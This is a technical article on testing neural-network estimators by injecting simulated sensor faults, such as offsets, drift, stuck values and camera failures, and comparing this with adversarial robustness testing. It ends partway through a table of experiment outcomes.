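# Software Fault Injection for Neural Estimators With Faulty Sensor Inputs, Compared With Adversarial Robustness Testing

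## Neural estimators, sensor faults and two ways of testing

A neural estimator is a trained neural network that computes a physical quantity from sensor readings. The quantity may be the charge left in a battery, the fuel an injector delivers, or an aircraft's angle of attack (the angle between its body and the oncoming air). Engineers use these networks where direct measurement is difficult or expensive. Other equipment acts on the estimate, so it matters how a broken sensor affects it.

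Dependability engineers study how computer systems fail. In fault injection, they introduce faults on purpose and count how often the system fails. Machine-learning researchers use adversarial robustness testing to search for the small input change that does the most damage. Both methods feed altered readings to a network and examine its output, so they are easy to confuse.

### What a neural estimator does

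In a recent example, Smith, Swift and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories estimated the angle of attack of a hollow steel cone in a hypersonic wind tunnel from vibration alone. *Estimating Flow Velocity and Vehicle Angle-of-Attack from Non-invasive Piezoelectric Structural Measurements* describes a row of 48 piezoelectric sensors on the cone's inner wall, which turn vibration into voltage. A neural network takes 16 milliseconds of signal at a time, or 4,000 samples from each sensor, and returns two velocity components in the cone's own frame, v_x and v_y. The angle of attack is then arctan(v_y / v_x). The network, which has roughly 200,000 parameters, learned the relation between voltages and velocities from wind-tunnel runs in which the tunnel's own instruments supplied the correct values. On stretches of those same runs held out of training, and after some smoothing of the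 output, the mean error in the angle was 0.44 degrees.

An average like that does not show what angle the network would return if one of the 48 sensors were dead. Faulty inputs are plausible even in a laboratory. During the experiment, electromagnetic interference added noise to the voltages, and the team had to remove it by signal processing.

Most published work on the robustness of neural networks concerns classifiers, which choose a label from a fixed list. The label is either right or wrong, and a small disturbance often leaves it unchanged. An estimator returns a number on a continuous scale, and nearly any change in the readings moves that number a little. Testers can often evaluate a classifier without a failure criterion, but they need one for an estimator, to define how large an error must be and how long it must last to count as a failure.

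Engineers also call these networks virtual sensors because they can replace a physical instrument. *Advantages of Neural Network Based Air Data Estimation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* presents using fewer external sensors as a main benefit, which reduces cost and maintenance. But an aircraft without a vane to measure the angle of attack has one fewer reading to compare the estimate with.

### Fault, error and failure

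Dependability engineering distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, although everyday speech uses the words almost interchangeably. The usual reference is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

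All three depend on where one draws the system boundary, because one component's failure is an external fault for the next. For example, a failed accelerometer is an external fault for an angle-of-attack estimator that has its measurements among its inputs.

| Boundary drawn around | Fault | Error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accelerometer | A broken wire inside the sensor | No signal at its output stage | The sensor reports zero |
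| The neural estimator | The sensor's zero reading | A zero in the input vector, and wrong values in the layers after it | The estimator delivers a wrong angle |
| The flight control system | The wrong angle | A wrong command in the controller's memory | A wrong control action |

The chain can stop at any step. If the true acceleration is close to zero, a reading of zero does no harm. If the network has learned to rely mostly on other inputs, the estimated angle barely changes. According to Avižienis and colleagues, an external fault can harm a system only through an existing internal fault, which they call a vulnerability. In a neural estimator, the likely source of this vulnerability is training. If the training data included no missing readings, there is no particular reason to expect the network to handle one well.

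An estimator can fail without the vehicle failing. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) describes a battery-charge estimator with a simple conventional monitor that can block the estimate before the battery overheats. However, the monitor relies on voltage and temperature, which the estimator also uses. If they share sensors, a bad voltage reading can cause errors in both at once.

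### From pin probes to software tools

Fault injection began with hardware. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* (Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, 1997) divides the hardware methods by whether the injector touches the circuit. In contact methods, engineers force currents or voltages onto the pins of a chip. Messaline, a tool from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, could do this at up to 32 points at once. In non-contact methods, engineers expose the chip to heavy-ion radiation or an electromagnetic field, and cannot choose exactly where and when the fault occurs. The FIST system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden held two processors in a vacuum chamber and irradiated only one, so engineers could detect errors by comparing it with the other. Present-day testing uses the same idea in the reference run, which repeats the experiment without the fault.

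Software-implemented fault injection, or SWIFI, uses a program instead of a probe or radiation source to deliberately corrupt a system's data or state. One of the first tools, FIAT, linked extra routines into the program under test to alter its memory on command. FERRARI, from the University of Texas at Austin, used software traps, which are special instructions that interrupt the program at a chosen point so that the injector can change a register or memory location before the program continues. Xception, from the University of Coimbra in Portugal, needed no inserted traps because it used the processor's own debugging and monitoring features. Hsueh and colleagues report that in experiments with Xception, up to 73 percent of the injected faults for certain parts of the processor led to wrong results that went undetected.

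Software injection is cheap and flexible, but it cannot reach parts of a chip that software cannot address, and the injector may disturb the program it is testing. The method has still become part of routine safety practice, and ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, recommends it.

### Corrupting the data instead of the machine

FIAT, FERRARI and Xception imitate faults in the computer by writing into registers or memory. Testing a neural estimator with faulty sensor inputs instead involves changing the readings between the sensor and the network, while leaving the processor, the program and the network's parameters unchanged. This imitates faults outside the computer, such as a cracked wire or a blocked probe.

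Corrupting an estimator's sensor inputs in software is, strictly speaking, error injection at an interface. The tester supplies the value that a broken sensor would have delivered, without breaking a sensor. The looser term "fault injection" is also defensible, because practitioners use it and because, for the estimator, a bad reading is an external fault.

Injecting errors at the interface lets testers treat the network as a black box, without waiting for a hidden defect to show itself. The tests are realistic, however, only if the injected values resemble what real faults produce. Natella, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*, examined this assumption for conventional software by planting more than 10,000 bugs in C and C++ components and recording what came out at the components' interfaces. Flipped bits, a traditional choice for this kind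 of injection, seldom appeared. Most corrupted values differed from the correct ones by a small offset, and the corruption could spread over far more data than the usual tests alter. These figures do not carry over to sensors, but there too, a tester who picks errors out of habit may be testing for events that rarely happen.

Skoglund and colleagues used software fault injection to test a published recurrent network that estimates a battery's charge from voltage, current and temperature. In each run they held a single bit of one input at 0 or at 1 for a whole discharge cycle, then compared the estimates with those from clean data. The stuck bit is an old model of a defect in digital hardware, but once the fault is in the input data, its origin hardly matters. The inputs are 64-bit floating-point numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and holding the third bit at 0 divides such a number by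 2^512. The result is effectively zero, the same value that a sensor stuck at the bottom of its range would give.

Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature readings more than the voltage or current readings, yet temperature faults had the smallest effect on the estimated charge and voltage faults had the largest. The size of an input error was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the estimate, which is a reason to run the experiment and not just inspect the corrupted data.

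### Techniques that look similar

In the literature on neural networks, "fault injection" more often means altering the network's own weights (its stored parameters) or activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that flips bits in either to imitate hardware faults, such as transient bit flips in memory, and compares the damaged network with the original on the same input. A network with 10 million 16-bit parameters has 160 million bits to flip, so much recent work tries to reduce the number of experiments. *TreeFI* (2026), for instance, groups values that respond to a bit flip in similar ways and samples from the groups.

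*Pros and Cons of Fault Injection Approaches for the Reliability Assessment* (Ruospo, Matana Luza and colleagues, 2021) lists input images alongside neurons and weights as places where a tester can inject an error. The term "fault injection" therefore covers errors in the input and errors in the network itself, although the two test different things. A bit flip in a weight changes the function that the network computes. A sensor fault leaves that function and its computation intact, so the bad estimate is exactly what the trained network gives for that input. A second processor running the same network would expose many hardware errors, but it would agree with the first if both received the same bad reading. *FaultGene* (2026), which concerns test rigs for autonomous driving, treats delayed and misaligned sensors as one kind of injection and bit flips in processor registers as another.

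Physical fault attacks also target the computation, but with hostile intent. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) studies how single electromagnetic pulses affect a commercial neural-network accelerator. It also reviews earlier work in which researchers used a laser to induce faults and showed that sign-bit flips could help an attacker reconstruct a network's parameters. In all these cases, the sensors may be working correctly.

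Fuzzing feeds a program random inputs, usually to make it crash or hang. A neural estimator seldom does either, because it will turn almost any list of finite numbers into another number. The dangerous outcome is a plausible wrong answer. Skoglund and colleagues left the first two bits of each input unchanged because changing them might produce values large enough to raise an exception in the code, which is the kind of failure fuzzing is usually meant to cause.

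Image-corruption benchmarks are closer to sensor fault injection. They apply effects such as blur, noise or fog to photographs at fixed strengths and measure how many a classifier still labels correctly. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a well-known benchmark of this kind from 2019 alongside older fault-injection tools. The corrupted photographs usually still show the scene, whereas a dead sensor can remove a quantity entirely. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) is a closer match for time series, with eight test scenarios based on documented sensor faults such as drifts, spikes and stuck readings.

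Training a network with noisy or faulty data is meant to improve its behaviour, but testing is still needed to show whether it does, preferably with some faults that the training did not contain.

### The search for the worst input

An adversarial test starts with a perturbation set, the input changes that the tester allows, often all those below a fixed size. It then searches that set for the worst-case perturbation, the one that damages the output most. *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020) applies this method to an estimator of injected fuel. The limits, based on measured sensor noise, were 1 percent for each entry in one sensor's time series and 0.1 percent for another sensor's single reading. The search took ten steps, each guided by the network's gradient, which indicates how the error responds to a small change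 in each reading. On one example, the relative error rose from 4 to 15 percent, although no reading changed by more than ordinary noise might change it.

An altered sensor signal is an external fault by the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues, and an attack if someone produces it with malice. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats corrupted data and external attacks as two branches of fault injection. Fault injection can also search for harmful cases, as adversarial testing does, rather than draw faults at random. For example, the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes DriveFI, a fault-injection tool for autonomous vehicles that looks for the situations and faults with the greatest effect on safety.

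But an estimator could pass either test and fail the other. A dead sensor may shift a reading by its entire range, far outside a 1 percent limit, and thousands of randomly chosen sensor faults may never produce the faint pattern found in ten gradient steps. How do the tests differ, and what can an engineer claim about safety when an estimator passes each one?

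## Fault models for sensor inputs

Before injecting faults, a tester must define a fault model, which describes what a broken sensor would send to the network. It specifies each fault's type, the channel it affects, its size, its timing and, if known, its frequency. An adversarial test usually needs only a limit on the size of the change to the input.

### Common faults as formulas

Let x(t) be the reading a healthy sensor would deliver at time t, and y(t) the reading the network receives. The formulas below give y(t) while the fault is active. Otherwise, y(t) = x(t).

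| Fault | Reading received | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Offset (bias) | y(t) = x(t) + b | Poor calibration, degraded sensing material |
| Gain error | y(t) = a·x(t) | Wiring problems, ageing material |
| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + r·(t − t₀), starting at t₀ | Slow ageing, chemical exposure |
| Stuck value | y(t) = c | Disconnected wire, loss of power |
| Null output | No number at all | Crashed driver, dead communication link |
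| Added noise | y(t) = x(t) + ε(t), with ε(t) random | Electronic interference, vibration |
| Spikes | y(t) = x(t) + A at a few isolated times | Unstable electrical contact |
| Saturation | y(t) = x(t), cut off at a lower limit L and an upper limit U | True value beyond the sensor's range |
| Delay | y(t) = x(t − d) | Slow processing inside the sensor |
| Lost samples | No new reading at some times t | Lost data packets |
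| Misalignment in time | Each channel i has its own delay: yᵢ(t) = xᵢ(t − dᵢ) | Clocks out of step |
| Misalignment in space | y₁ = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ, for two axes turned by θ | Sensor shifted in its mounting |

*Sensing the Unknowns* (Attarha and Förster, 2024) lists most of these causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) adds the timing and alignment faults for cameras, radar and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light).

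Several rows are the same formula with different parameter values. For the motion sensors and satellite receiver of a drone, *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) uses a gain k(t) and an offset d(t), which amounts to y(t) = k(t)·x(t) + d(t). A healthy sensor has k = 1 and d = 0. A constant nonzero d gives an offset, a changing d gives a drift, and a k other than 1 gives a gain error.

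The same fault name can refer to different formulas in different papers. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, "drift" is a constant added across the whole input window, which the table above calls an offset. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) test estimators with a drift that starts from zero in every input window and, at full severity, reaches three standard deviations of the channel by the last sample. Real drift can be far slower. *Self-Calibration Methods for Uncontrolled Environments in Sensor Networks* (2019) cites a data sheet that limits the change in an electrochemical sensor's gain to 5 percent per year. Over a window of a few seconds, a drift that slow would look the same as a fixed error.

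A network cannot compute with a missing number, so when a sensor has null output, other software has to supply a value. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released repeats the last good image for a camera and supplies an empty scan for a LiDAR or radar. If the supplied value is zero, its meaning depends on how the inputs are scaled. The battery estimator that Skoglund and colleagues tested takes inputs scaled from 0 to 1, so zero is the bottom of the range. Brandt and colleagues instead subtract each channel's mean and divide by its standard deviation, so writing zeros into their data simulates an average reading rather than a sensor stuck at the bottom of its range.

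Replacing a sensor channel with its average may simulate a repair, since a monitor that detects a fault can make the same substitution. Brandt and colleagues tried this on a network trained with randomly blanked channels, and its error rose by only about 3 percent on average.

Even a small spatial misalignment can cause a significant error. When an accelerometer tilts by 2 degrees, about 3.5 percent (sin 2°) of the acceleration along one axis appears on another. If the first axis was aligned with gravity, the tilt adds a false 0.34 m/s² to the second axis's reading.

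### Onset, duration and affected channels

A formula gives only the shape of a fault, so the tester also has to choose when the fault starts and how long it lasts. *Tureis* (2026), which deals with smart-home sensors, includes both in the definition. A stuck sensor delivers a constant s from sample τ up to sample τ + Δ, and the true reading at all other times. Here τ is the onset and Δ is the duration. The constant may lie inside or outside the expected range, and a constant inside the range is harder to notice.

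The harm a fault does can depend on when it starts. A thermometer that sticks while the temperature is steady does no harm until the temperature changes. Drawing the starting point at random, as *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) does for faults in vibration sensors, is one way to avoid testing only convenient moments.

Faults also differ in persistence, and ISO 26262 classes them as permanent, intermittent or transient. Possenti and colleagues imitate the longer-lasting ones with bursts, or unbroken runs of faulty frames. A crack in a lens keeps the same pattern throughout a burst, while a passing disturbance gets a new random pattern in each frame. For parts that wear out, such as a laser, the fault can worsen from mild to extreme during the burst. Delays are 1, 2, 4 or 8 frames long, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds for a camera that takes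 ten images per second.

Fault models also differ in how many channels they corrupt. Brandt and colleagues corrupt one channel at a time, which shows how much the estimate depends on each. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* corrupts a randomly chosen subset. Real faults can also affect several channels through a shared cause, such as a common power supply or a hot compartment.

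Correlation between channels matters because engineers often rely on one sensor to make up for another. Suppose a network in effect averages m sensors. Each has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the averaged error is then

σ · √((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m).

With four sensors, this is 0.5σ when errors are independent (ρ = 0), 0.79σ when ρ = 0.5, and σ when ρ = 1, in which case the extra sensors do not help. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors often assume independent errors, and that software and calibration faults can break this assumption while each sensor still appears healthy.

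### Three faults on the same signal

In this example, ten temperature readings, in degrees Celsius, rise to a peak and fall again. A fault starts at the fourth sample and lasts to the end. The fault is an offset of 3 degrees, a drift of 1 degree per sample, or a sensor stuck at its third reading.

| Sample | True reading | Offset | Drift | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
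| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 27 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| 5 | 28 | 31 | 30 | 25 |
| 6 | 27 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 7 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 25 |
| 8 | 22 | 25 | 27 | 25 |
| 9 | 20 | 23 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 25 |

The average error over the seven faulty samples is 3 degrees for the offset, 4 for the drift and 1 for the stuck value. The stuck fault is the mildest by this measure because its positive and negative errors partly cancel. Its reading at sample 7 is correct.

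After the peak, the true temperature falls by 9 degrees, the offset reading also by 9, the drifting reading by only 4, and the stuck reading not at all. An estimator that relies on the rate of change would therefore work well under the offset, apart from the jump at sample 4, but it would underestimate the cooling under drift and miss it completely with the stuck sensor. None of the readings exceeds 31 degrees, so a simple check for impossible values would probably not catch any of these faults.

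### What independent Gaussian noise leaves out

Gaussian noise is easy to inject. The tester adds an independent random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, to each sample on each channel. These errors tend to cancel. If a network averages n samples, noise with standard deviation σ shrinks to σ/√n, but an offset stays the same size. The wind-tunnel angle-of-attack estimator takes in 4,000 samples per sensor, so averaging them would reduce the noise by a factor of about 63.

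Adams, DeCollo and colleagues, in *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator* (2025), worked out how noise and offset faults affect two common summaries of a signal, its mean and its variance. Independent noise leaves the mean unchanged on average and adds its own variance to the signal's. An offset shifts the mean but does not change the variance.

They then corrupted 17 sensors one after another, starting with the least important, and trained classifiers to judge the state of the hydraulic system. Classifiers that used only the means stayed accurate until more than ten sensors were noisy, but they soon lost accuracy when the sensors had offsets. Classifiers that used only the variances lost accuracy almost as soon as noise was added, but offsets did not harm them. The experiment shows that a model can look robust simply because the tester chose a fault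 that its input features cancel out. It does not show how a trained model responds when a sensor breaks in service, because the faults were in the training data and the test data were clean.

The benchmark by Brandt and colleagues is closer to how a neural estimator is used. They injected ten kinds of fault into nine datasets, including datasets on battery charge, heart rate and the sideways velocity of racing cars, and compared each model's error on the faulty data with its error on clean data. On average across the models, soft saturation raised the error by 7 percent and a channel stuck at a constant value raised it by 92 percent.

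The best model also depended on the fault. XGBoost, which combines decision trees and is not a neural network, performed best with noise and spikes. A neural network pretrained to reconstruct corrupted channels performed best with offsets, drifts and stuck values. An engineer who tested only with noise would have picked XGBoost, even for sensors that mostly drift. Noise is still worth testing because it was the most harmful fault for two of the nine models.

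Gaussian noise also leaves the timing of the data unchanged, so it cannot reproduce a frozen reading, a delayed reading, or two channels that have drifted out of sync.

### Where a fault list comes from

Many teams start with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard procedure in reliability engineering. Engineers list how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what effect it would have. They then rank the failures by risk, which combines likelihood and severity, and decide what to do about the worst ones. The listed effects are the most useful result for fault injection because they describe what the sensor would output.

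The physical causes of a sensor's faults depend on how it works. Attarha and Förster describe three common types of sensor. One measures carbon dioxide by how much infrared light the gas absorbs, and a weakening lamp may cause an offset, a gain error, a drift or a stuck value. Another measures humidity with a polymer film that absorbs water, and dust or oil can fill the spaces where the water should go. The third, a thermistor, measures temperature through electrical resistance, and the current through it can warm it enough to falsify the reading.

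Brandt and colleagues recount that a NASA-led team sorted the faults of eight common sensor types into five categories (offset, drift, gain error, noise and complete failure). The team found that the faults depend on how the sensor works, not on where it is used, so engineers can reuse fault lists across industries. For example, an engineer testing a battery estimator can take thermometer faults from an aerospace list if the thermometers work the same way.

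Data sheets help set the size of injected faults because they give the accuracy expected of a healthy sensor, and a larger error can be treated as a fault. Attarha and Förster used such limits to label their recordings. They counted a reading from their cheap temperature and humidity sensor as faulty if it was off by more than 2 degrees or 5 percent humidity, and a carbon dioxide reading as faulty if it was off by more than 50 parts per million. Recordings from healthy sensors give a realistic level for noise. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* matches its injected noise to the sensor's own noise.

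Field data would be the best source for fault models because they show which faults really occur. *Sensor Network Data Fault Types* (Ni, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2009) supports its list of faults with examples from real deployments. *Sensor Faults* (Sharma, Golubchik and Govindan, 2010) aims to measure how often three types of transient fault occur in practice. But recorded sensor faults are rare, and particular faults are just as hard to produce on purpose, according to *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, 2009), the NASA-led work mentioned above. Most fault lists therefore describe which faults could occur but not how often they do.

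### Ceccarelli and Secci's study of camera failures

Cameras provide an unusually complete example, from the first list of faults to their effect on a driving system. Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (published online in March 2022), applied FMEA to the front camera of a car. They divided it into five components:

- the lens
- the camera body
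- the Bayer filter, which lets the sensor record colour
- the image sensor, which turns light into numbers
- the image signal processor, which turns those numbers into a finished picture

The camera failure analysis lists each component's failures, their causes and their effects on the image. The usual risk ranking could not be completed because there was no reference data for rating the risks. All of these camera failures are external faults for the neural network that receives the images.

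Ceccarelli and Secci left some of the listed failures out of their experiments: those that produce no image, those without a clearly defined effect, and two they considered very rare. They also merged failures that look alike, such as dirt on the lens and dust on the sensor. They turned the rest into 130 configurations, each a particular failure at a particular strength.

They applied these camera failures to street scenes from KITTI, a public collection of driving images from Karlsruhe, and ran six car-detection networks on the results. Four of the networks (FastBox, SqueezeDet, SqueezeDet+ and ResNet50) use a single camera and received 480 images. The other two (DSGN and Disp R-CNN) use a stereo pair and received 500, with the failure in only one of the two cameras.

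The measure was average precision (AP), which is a detector's precision averaged over 40 levels of recall. Precision is the share of reported cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70 percent.

| Injected failure | Effect on AP |
|---|---|
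| Strong change in brightness | Drastic drop, even for stereo detectors with one healthy camera |
| Blur | No detector above 60 percent at a level where the cars were still recognisable by eye |
| Scratched or dirty lens | Mostly within 5 percent of the clean result |
| Lens flare | From 87 to 60 percent for FastBox and from 89 to 57 for SqueezeDet+, but at most 13 points lost by the stereo detectors |
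| Ice or condensation | Severe for all detectors at worst, depending on how much of the image it covers |
| Loss of colour (Bayer filter) | Below 10 percent for most, but only a 3 percent loss for DSGN when it drew flat boxes |
| Banding (faint parallel lines) | At worst from 88 to 84 percent |
| Dead pixels, up to 500 | At worst from 88 to 84 percent |
| Uncorrected colour fringes | Usually severe, for stereo detectors too |
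| Raw colour mosaic left unprocessed | Zero for the four single-camera detectors, little loss for Disp R-CNN |
| Noise left in the image | Gradual decline as the noise grows |

How bad a failure looked to a person was a poor predictor of how much it harmed the detectors. Most detectors tolerated obvious dirt and scratches but failed on black-and-white images, which people can read easily. None of the detectors had trained on images with altered colours. The zero for the unprocessed colour mosaic may be due more to the injection software than to the camera, because the software produced an image larger than the original and some detectors could not process it.

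Ceccarelli and Secci then tested 17 of the configurations in CARLA, a driving simulator. A trained network steered the simulated car using images from one front camera and the car's speed. The car had to reach a destination on a straight road, after one turn, or along a longer route, without colliding or running out of time. They ran each configuration 150 times and did 150 reference runs with clean images, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving.

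The car had 4 collisions with clean images, 5 with a single dead pixel and 6 with banding, so these two faults made little difference. The worst configurations were a black image, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. Some runs succeeded even with a black image, because a car can reach the end of an empty, straight road without seeing it. Most collisions happened in turns. In a few runs the car stopped to avoid another vehicle and never started again, which AP could not have shown.

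The broken-lens result is a warning that a fault one network tolerates may still defeat another. Most of the lens scratches had hardly affected the car detectors. The driving network had a different task and a much smaller input image, and it received only one of the broken-lens patterns.

The detectors date from 2016 or later and were already available when the study appeared, so the AP figures describe an older generation. Later work has so far added more to the fault lists than to these figures. In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) injected 13 camera failures in 103 configurations into pictures of traffic signs. Classifiers trained on such pictures were far more accurate on damaged images than ordinary classifiers were. On one dataset, this training also reduced errors on clean images from 82 to none out of 12,570.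 But the training and test images contained the same 103 configurations, so the result does not show how the classifiers would handle a new kind of damage.

Possenti and colleagues extended the list in November 2026 to 94 injection routines (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar). They demonstrated the routines on single frames and left measuring current detectors to future work.

### Do injected faults resemble real ones?

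The main objection to these fault models is that a real broken sensor may not behave like any formula in the table. Attarha and Förster tested this by aging one carbon dioxide sensor with heat, letting soil and debris build up on a humidity sensor, and using other sensors that had worn out naturally. The faulty readings did not look like a pure offset or drift.

To measure the difference, they trained classifiers to recognise faulty readings, using healthy readings and artificial faults, then tested them on data containing real faults. If the artificial faults were realistic, these classifiers should do about as well as ones trained on real faults. The accuracies below, in percent, are for a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

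| Faults in the training data | Humidity, worn sensor | Humidity, dirty sensor | Temperature, worn sensor | Carbon dioxide, heated sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61.3 | 44.1 | 61.9 | 50.1 |
| Offset only | 70.5 | 79.3 | 38.6 | 81.3 |
| Gain error only | 79.3 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 87.6 |
| Noise, offset and gain error together | 84.4 | 83.4 | 65.7 | 88.6 |
| Real faults | 85.3 | 84.8 | 63.1 | 88.9 |

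Training on the combination gave scores close to those from training on real faults in every column. Training on noise alone did not help the classifier recognize real sensor faults, since all four scores match those of a classifier that gives every reading the same label.

Attarha and Förster report the best result for each type of fault after trying different sizes, which overstates how well the artificial faults perform. When the classifier was a neural network, the pattern was much less regular, and on the worn humidity sensor the combination scored higher (75.3 percent) than real faults (62.3 percent). The experiment also measures fault detection, whereas a tester of estimators wants to know how the estimate changes. Still, the results support injecting faults in combination as well as singly.

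It also shows how to check a fault model against recorded data. The tester runs a degraded sensor next to a healthy one and fits a straight line to the pairs of readings. The slope gives the gain error, the intercept gives the offset, and the residuals should look like noise. If the residuals have a pattern, such as errors that grow with humidity, the fault model is incomplete. This check is limited by the supply of degraded sensors, and heating a sensor for a few days may not have the same effect as years of use.

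Where recordings are missing, faults can be modelled from physics instead, as Possenti and colleagues do in some of their routines. In fog, the strength of a LiDAR echo from distance r falls by the factor exp(−2σr), where σ here measures how strongly the fog weakens light. They take the visibility to be 3.912/σ, so an object at half that distance returns only 2 percent of the echo it would return in clear air. If a fraction f of a radar antenna's elements fail, the loss is −20·log₁₀(1 − f) decibels, or about 6 decibels when half of them fail. These formulas tie the size of the fault to something an engineer can measure, such as visibility in metres.

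Most of the toolkit's other settings are educated guesses, and Possenti and colleagues have not calibrated any of them against degraded hardware. They advise reading the results as "sensitivity evidence" and not as safety figures. The tests can show that a network is more sensitive to one fault than to another, but not how well it will perform with a sensor worn by years of use on a car.

Engineers can also inject faults further upstream, in hardware. Rai (2026), in *How GM “breaks” camera streams on purpose to help build safer vehicles*, describes a programmable chip at General Motors that replaces a camera and sends a video signal to the car's real computer. On command, the chip freezes frames, drops lines or corrupts data packets, and an additional board creates open and short circuits. Most real cameras cannot produce such faults on request, and engineers previously had to wait for them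 or tamper with cables.

The damaged signal passes through the car's own receiver and software, so engineers can see whether the result is an old image, a partial one or none, instead of guessing at the effects of null output and lost samples. However, the images come from a test-pattern generator, so this set-up cannot show how a network would respond to a damaged view of a real street.

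## How an injection campaign is run on a neural estimator

A fault list describes what can go wrong with each sensor. To turn it into a campaign, the tester must also choose the conditions in which each fault occurs, decide what to record, and reduce hundreds of records to a few figures. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) divides this work into four parts, known by their initials as FARM.

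### The FARM scheme

F is the set of faults to inject. A is the set of activities the system performs while the faults are present. R is the set of readouts, or everything the tester records, and M is the set of measures the tester computes from the readouts. Each experiment combines one fault with one activity and produces one record, but most measures require the records from the whole campaign.

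Arlat and colleagues developed the scheme for fault-tolerant computers such as Delta-4, a European distributed architecture. It applies to neural estimators with little change.

| Part | Fault-tolerant computer | Neural estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Faults (F) | A flipped memory bit at a given moment | A gyroscope (rotation sensor) stuck at its last value for 10 seconds |
| Activity (A) | A program and the data it processes | A flight manoeuvre or a battery discharge, with its load, weather and sensor noise |
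| Readouts (R) | Error signals, program results and their times | Readings before and after corruption, estimates, true values, alarms and their times |
| Measures (M) | Coverage, time to detect an error | Error compared with the reference run, share of runs that fail, time to an alarm |

Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, count the possible faults by multiplying the number of fault types by the number of locations and the number of injection times. For sensor faults, the possible sizes and durations also multiply the total. An estimator with seven input channels, ten fault types and 20 sizes has 1,400 combinations, or 140,000 with 100 possible starting times. Testers usually have to sample, but Benso and Di Carlo still advise them to calculate the total, because nobody can judge how well a sample represents a set of unknown size.

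In an ordinary computer, the activity determines whether the program uses the corrupted memory. In a neural estimator, it also determines how wrong the corrupted reading is, since a stuck sensor does no harm while the true value stays constant. To avoid biased results, Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing both faults and activities at random from those expected in service. For an airliner, that would mean mostly cruising flight, with take-offs, landings and turbulence in their usual proportions.

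A half-hour run at 20 estimates per second yields only 36,000 numbers, so the tester has room to store every estimate, not just whether the run passed. Arlat and Moraes, in *Collecting, Analyzing and Archiving Results from Fault Injection Experiments*, recommend keeping enough detail for others to analyse the results from a different viewpoint. A customer with stricter requirements could then apply a tighter failure criterion without repeating any runs.

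The measures describe what happens once a fault is present. As Arlat and Moraes point out, the measures do not usually account for how often faults occur.

### One experiment, step by step

The procedure below runs n independent experiments with one fault in each.

```
repeat for i = 1 to n:
    a = draw an operating condition
    f = draw a fault (type, channel, size, start, duration)

    reset filters, network and random seed
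    reference = run a without a fault

    reset filters, network and random seed
    for each time step t in a:
        x = raw sensor readings at t
        if f is active at t: x = corrupt(x, f)
        estimate = network(preprocess(x))
        record t, x, estimate and any alarms

    outcome[i] = classify(record, reference, true values)

compute the measures from all outcomes
```

The resets matter because filters and some networks carry information from one time step to the next, so a fault in one run could affect the following run. Restoring the random seed gives both runs the same simulated noise, so any difference between them comes from the fault. Recorded data already contains the noise.

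The reference run shows how much of the error is due to the fault. If an estimated angle is off by 2.1 degrees with a fault and by 1.9 degrees without it, the fault is not the main source of error. The tester also needs the true value, because comparing faulty estimates only with clean-data estimates, as Skoglund and colleagues did in their battery test, measures how far a fault moves the estimate but not whether the estimate moves away from the true charge.

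When the test replays a recording, the estimate cannot influence what happens next. In a full flight simulation, a wrong estimate of the angle may cause the autopilot to raise the nose, and the faulty run then follows a different path from the reference run. Simulation is more realistic and can reveal failures that a recording cannot. But the two runs no longer match moment by moment, so the tester has to compare each estimate with the true angle from the same run.

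The last step sorts the runs by outcome. The table below adapts the outcomes that Arlat and colleagues distinguished for Delta-4.

| Readings changed? | Estimate | Alarm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Same as in the reference run | No | Fault not activated |
| Yes | Acceptable | No | Tolerated, or not yet harmful |
| Yes | Acceptable | Yes | Detected without harm |
| Yes | Unacceptable | Yes | Depends on the timing |
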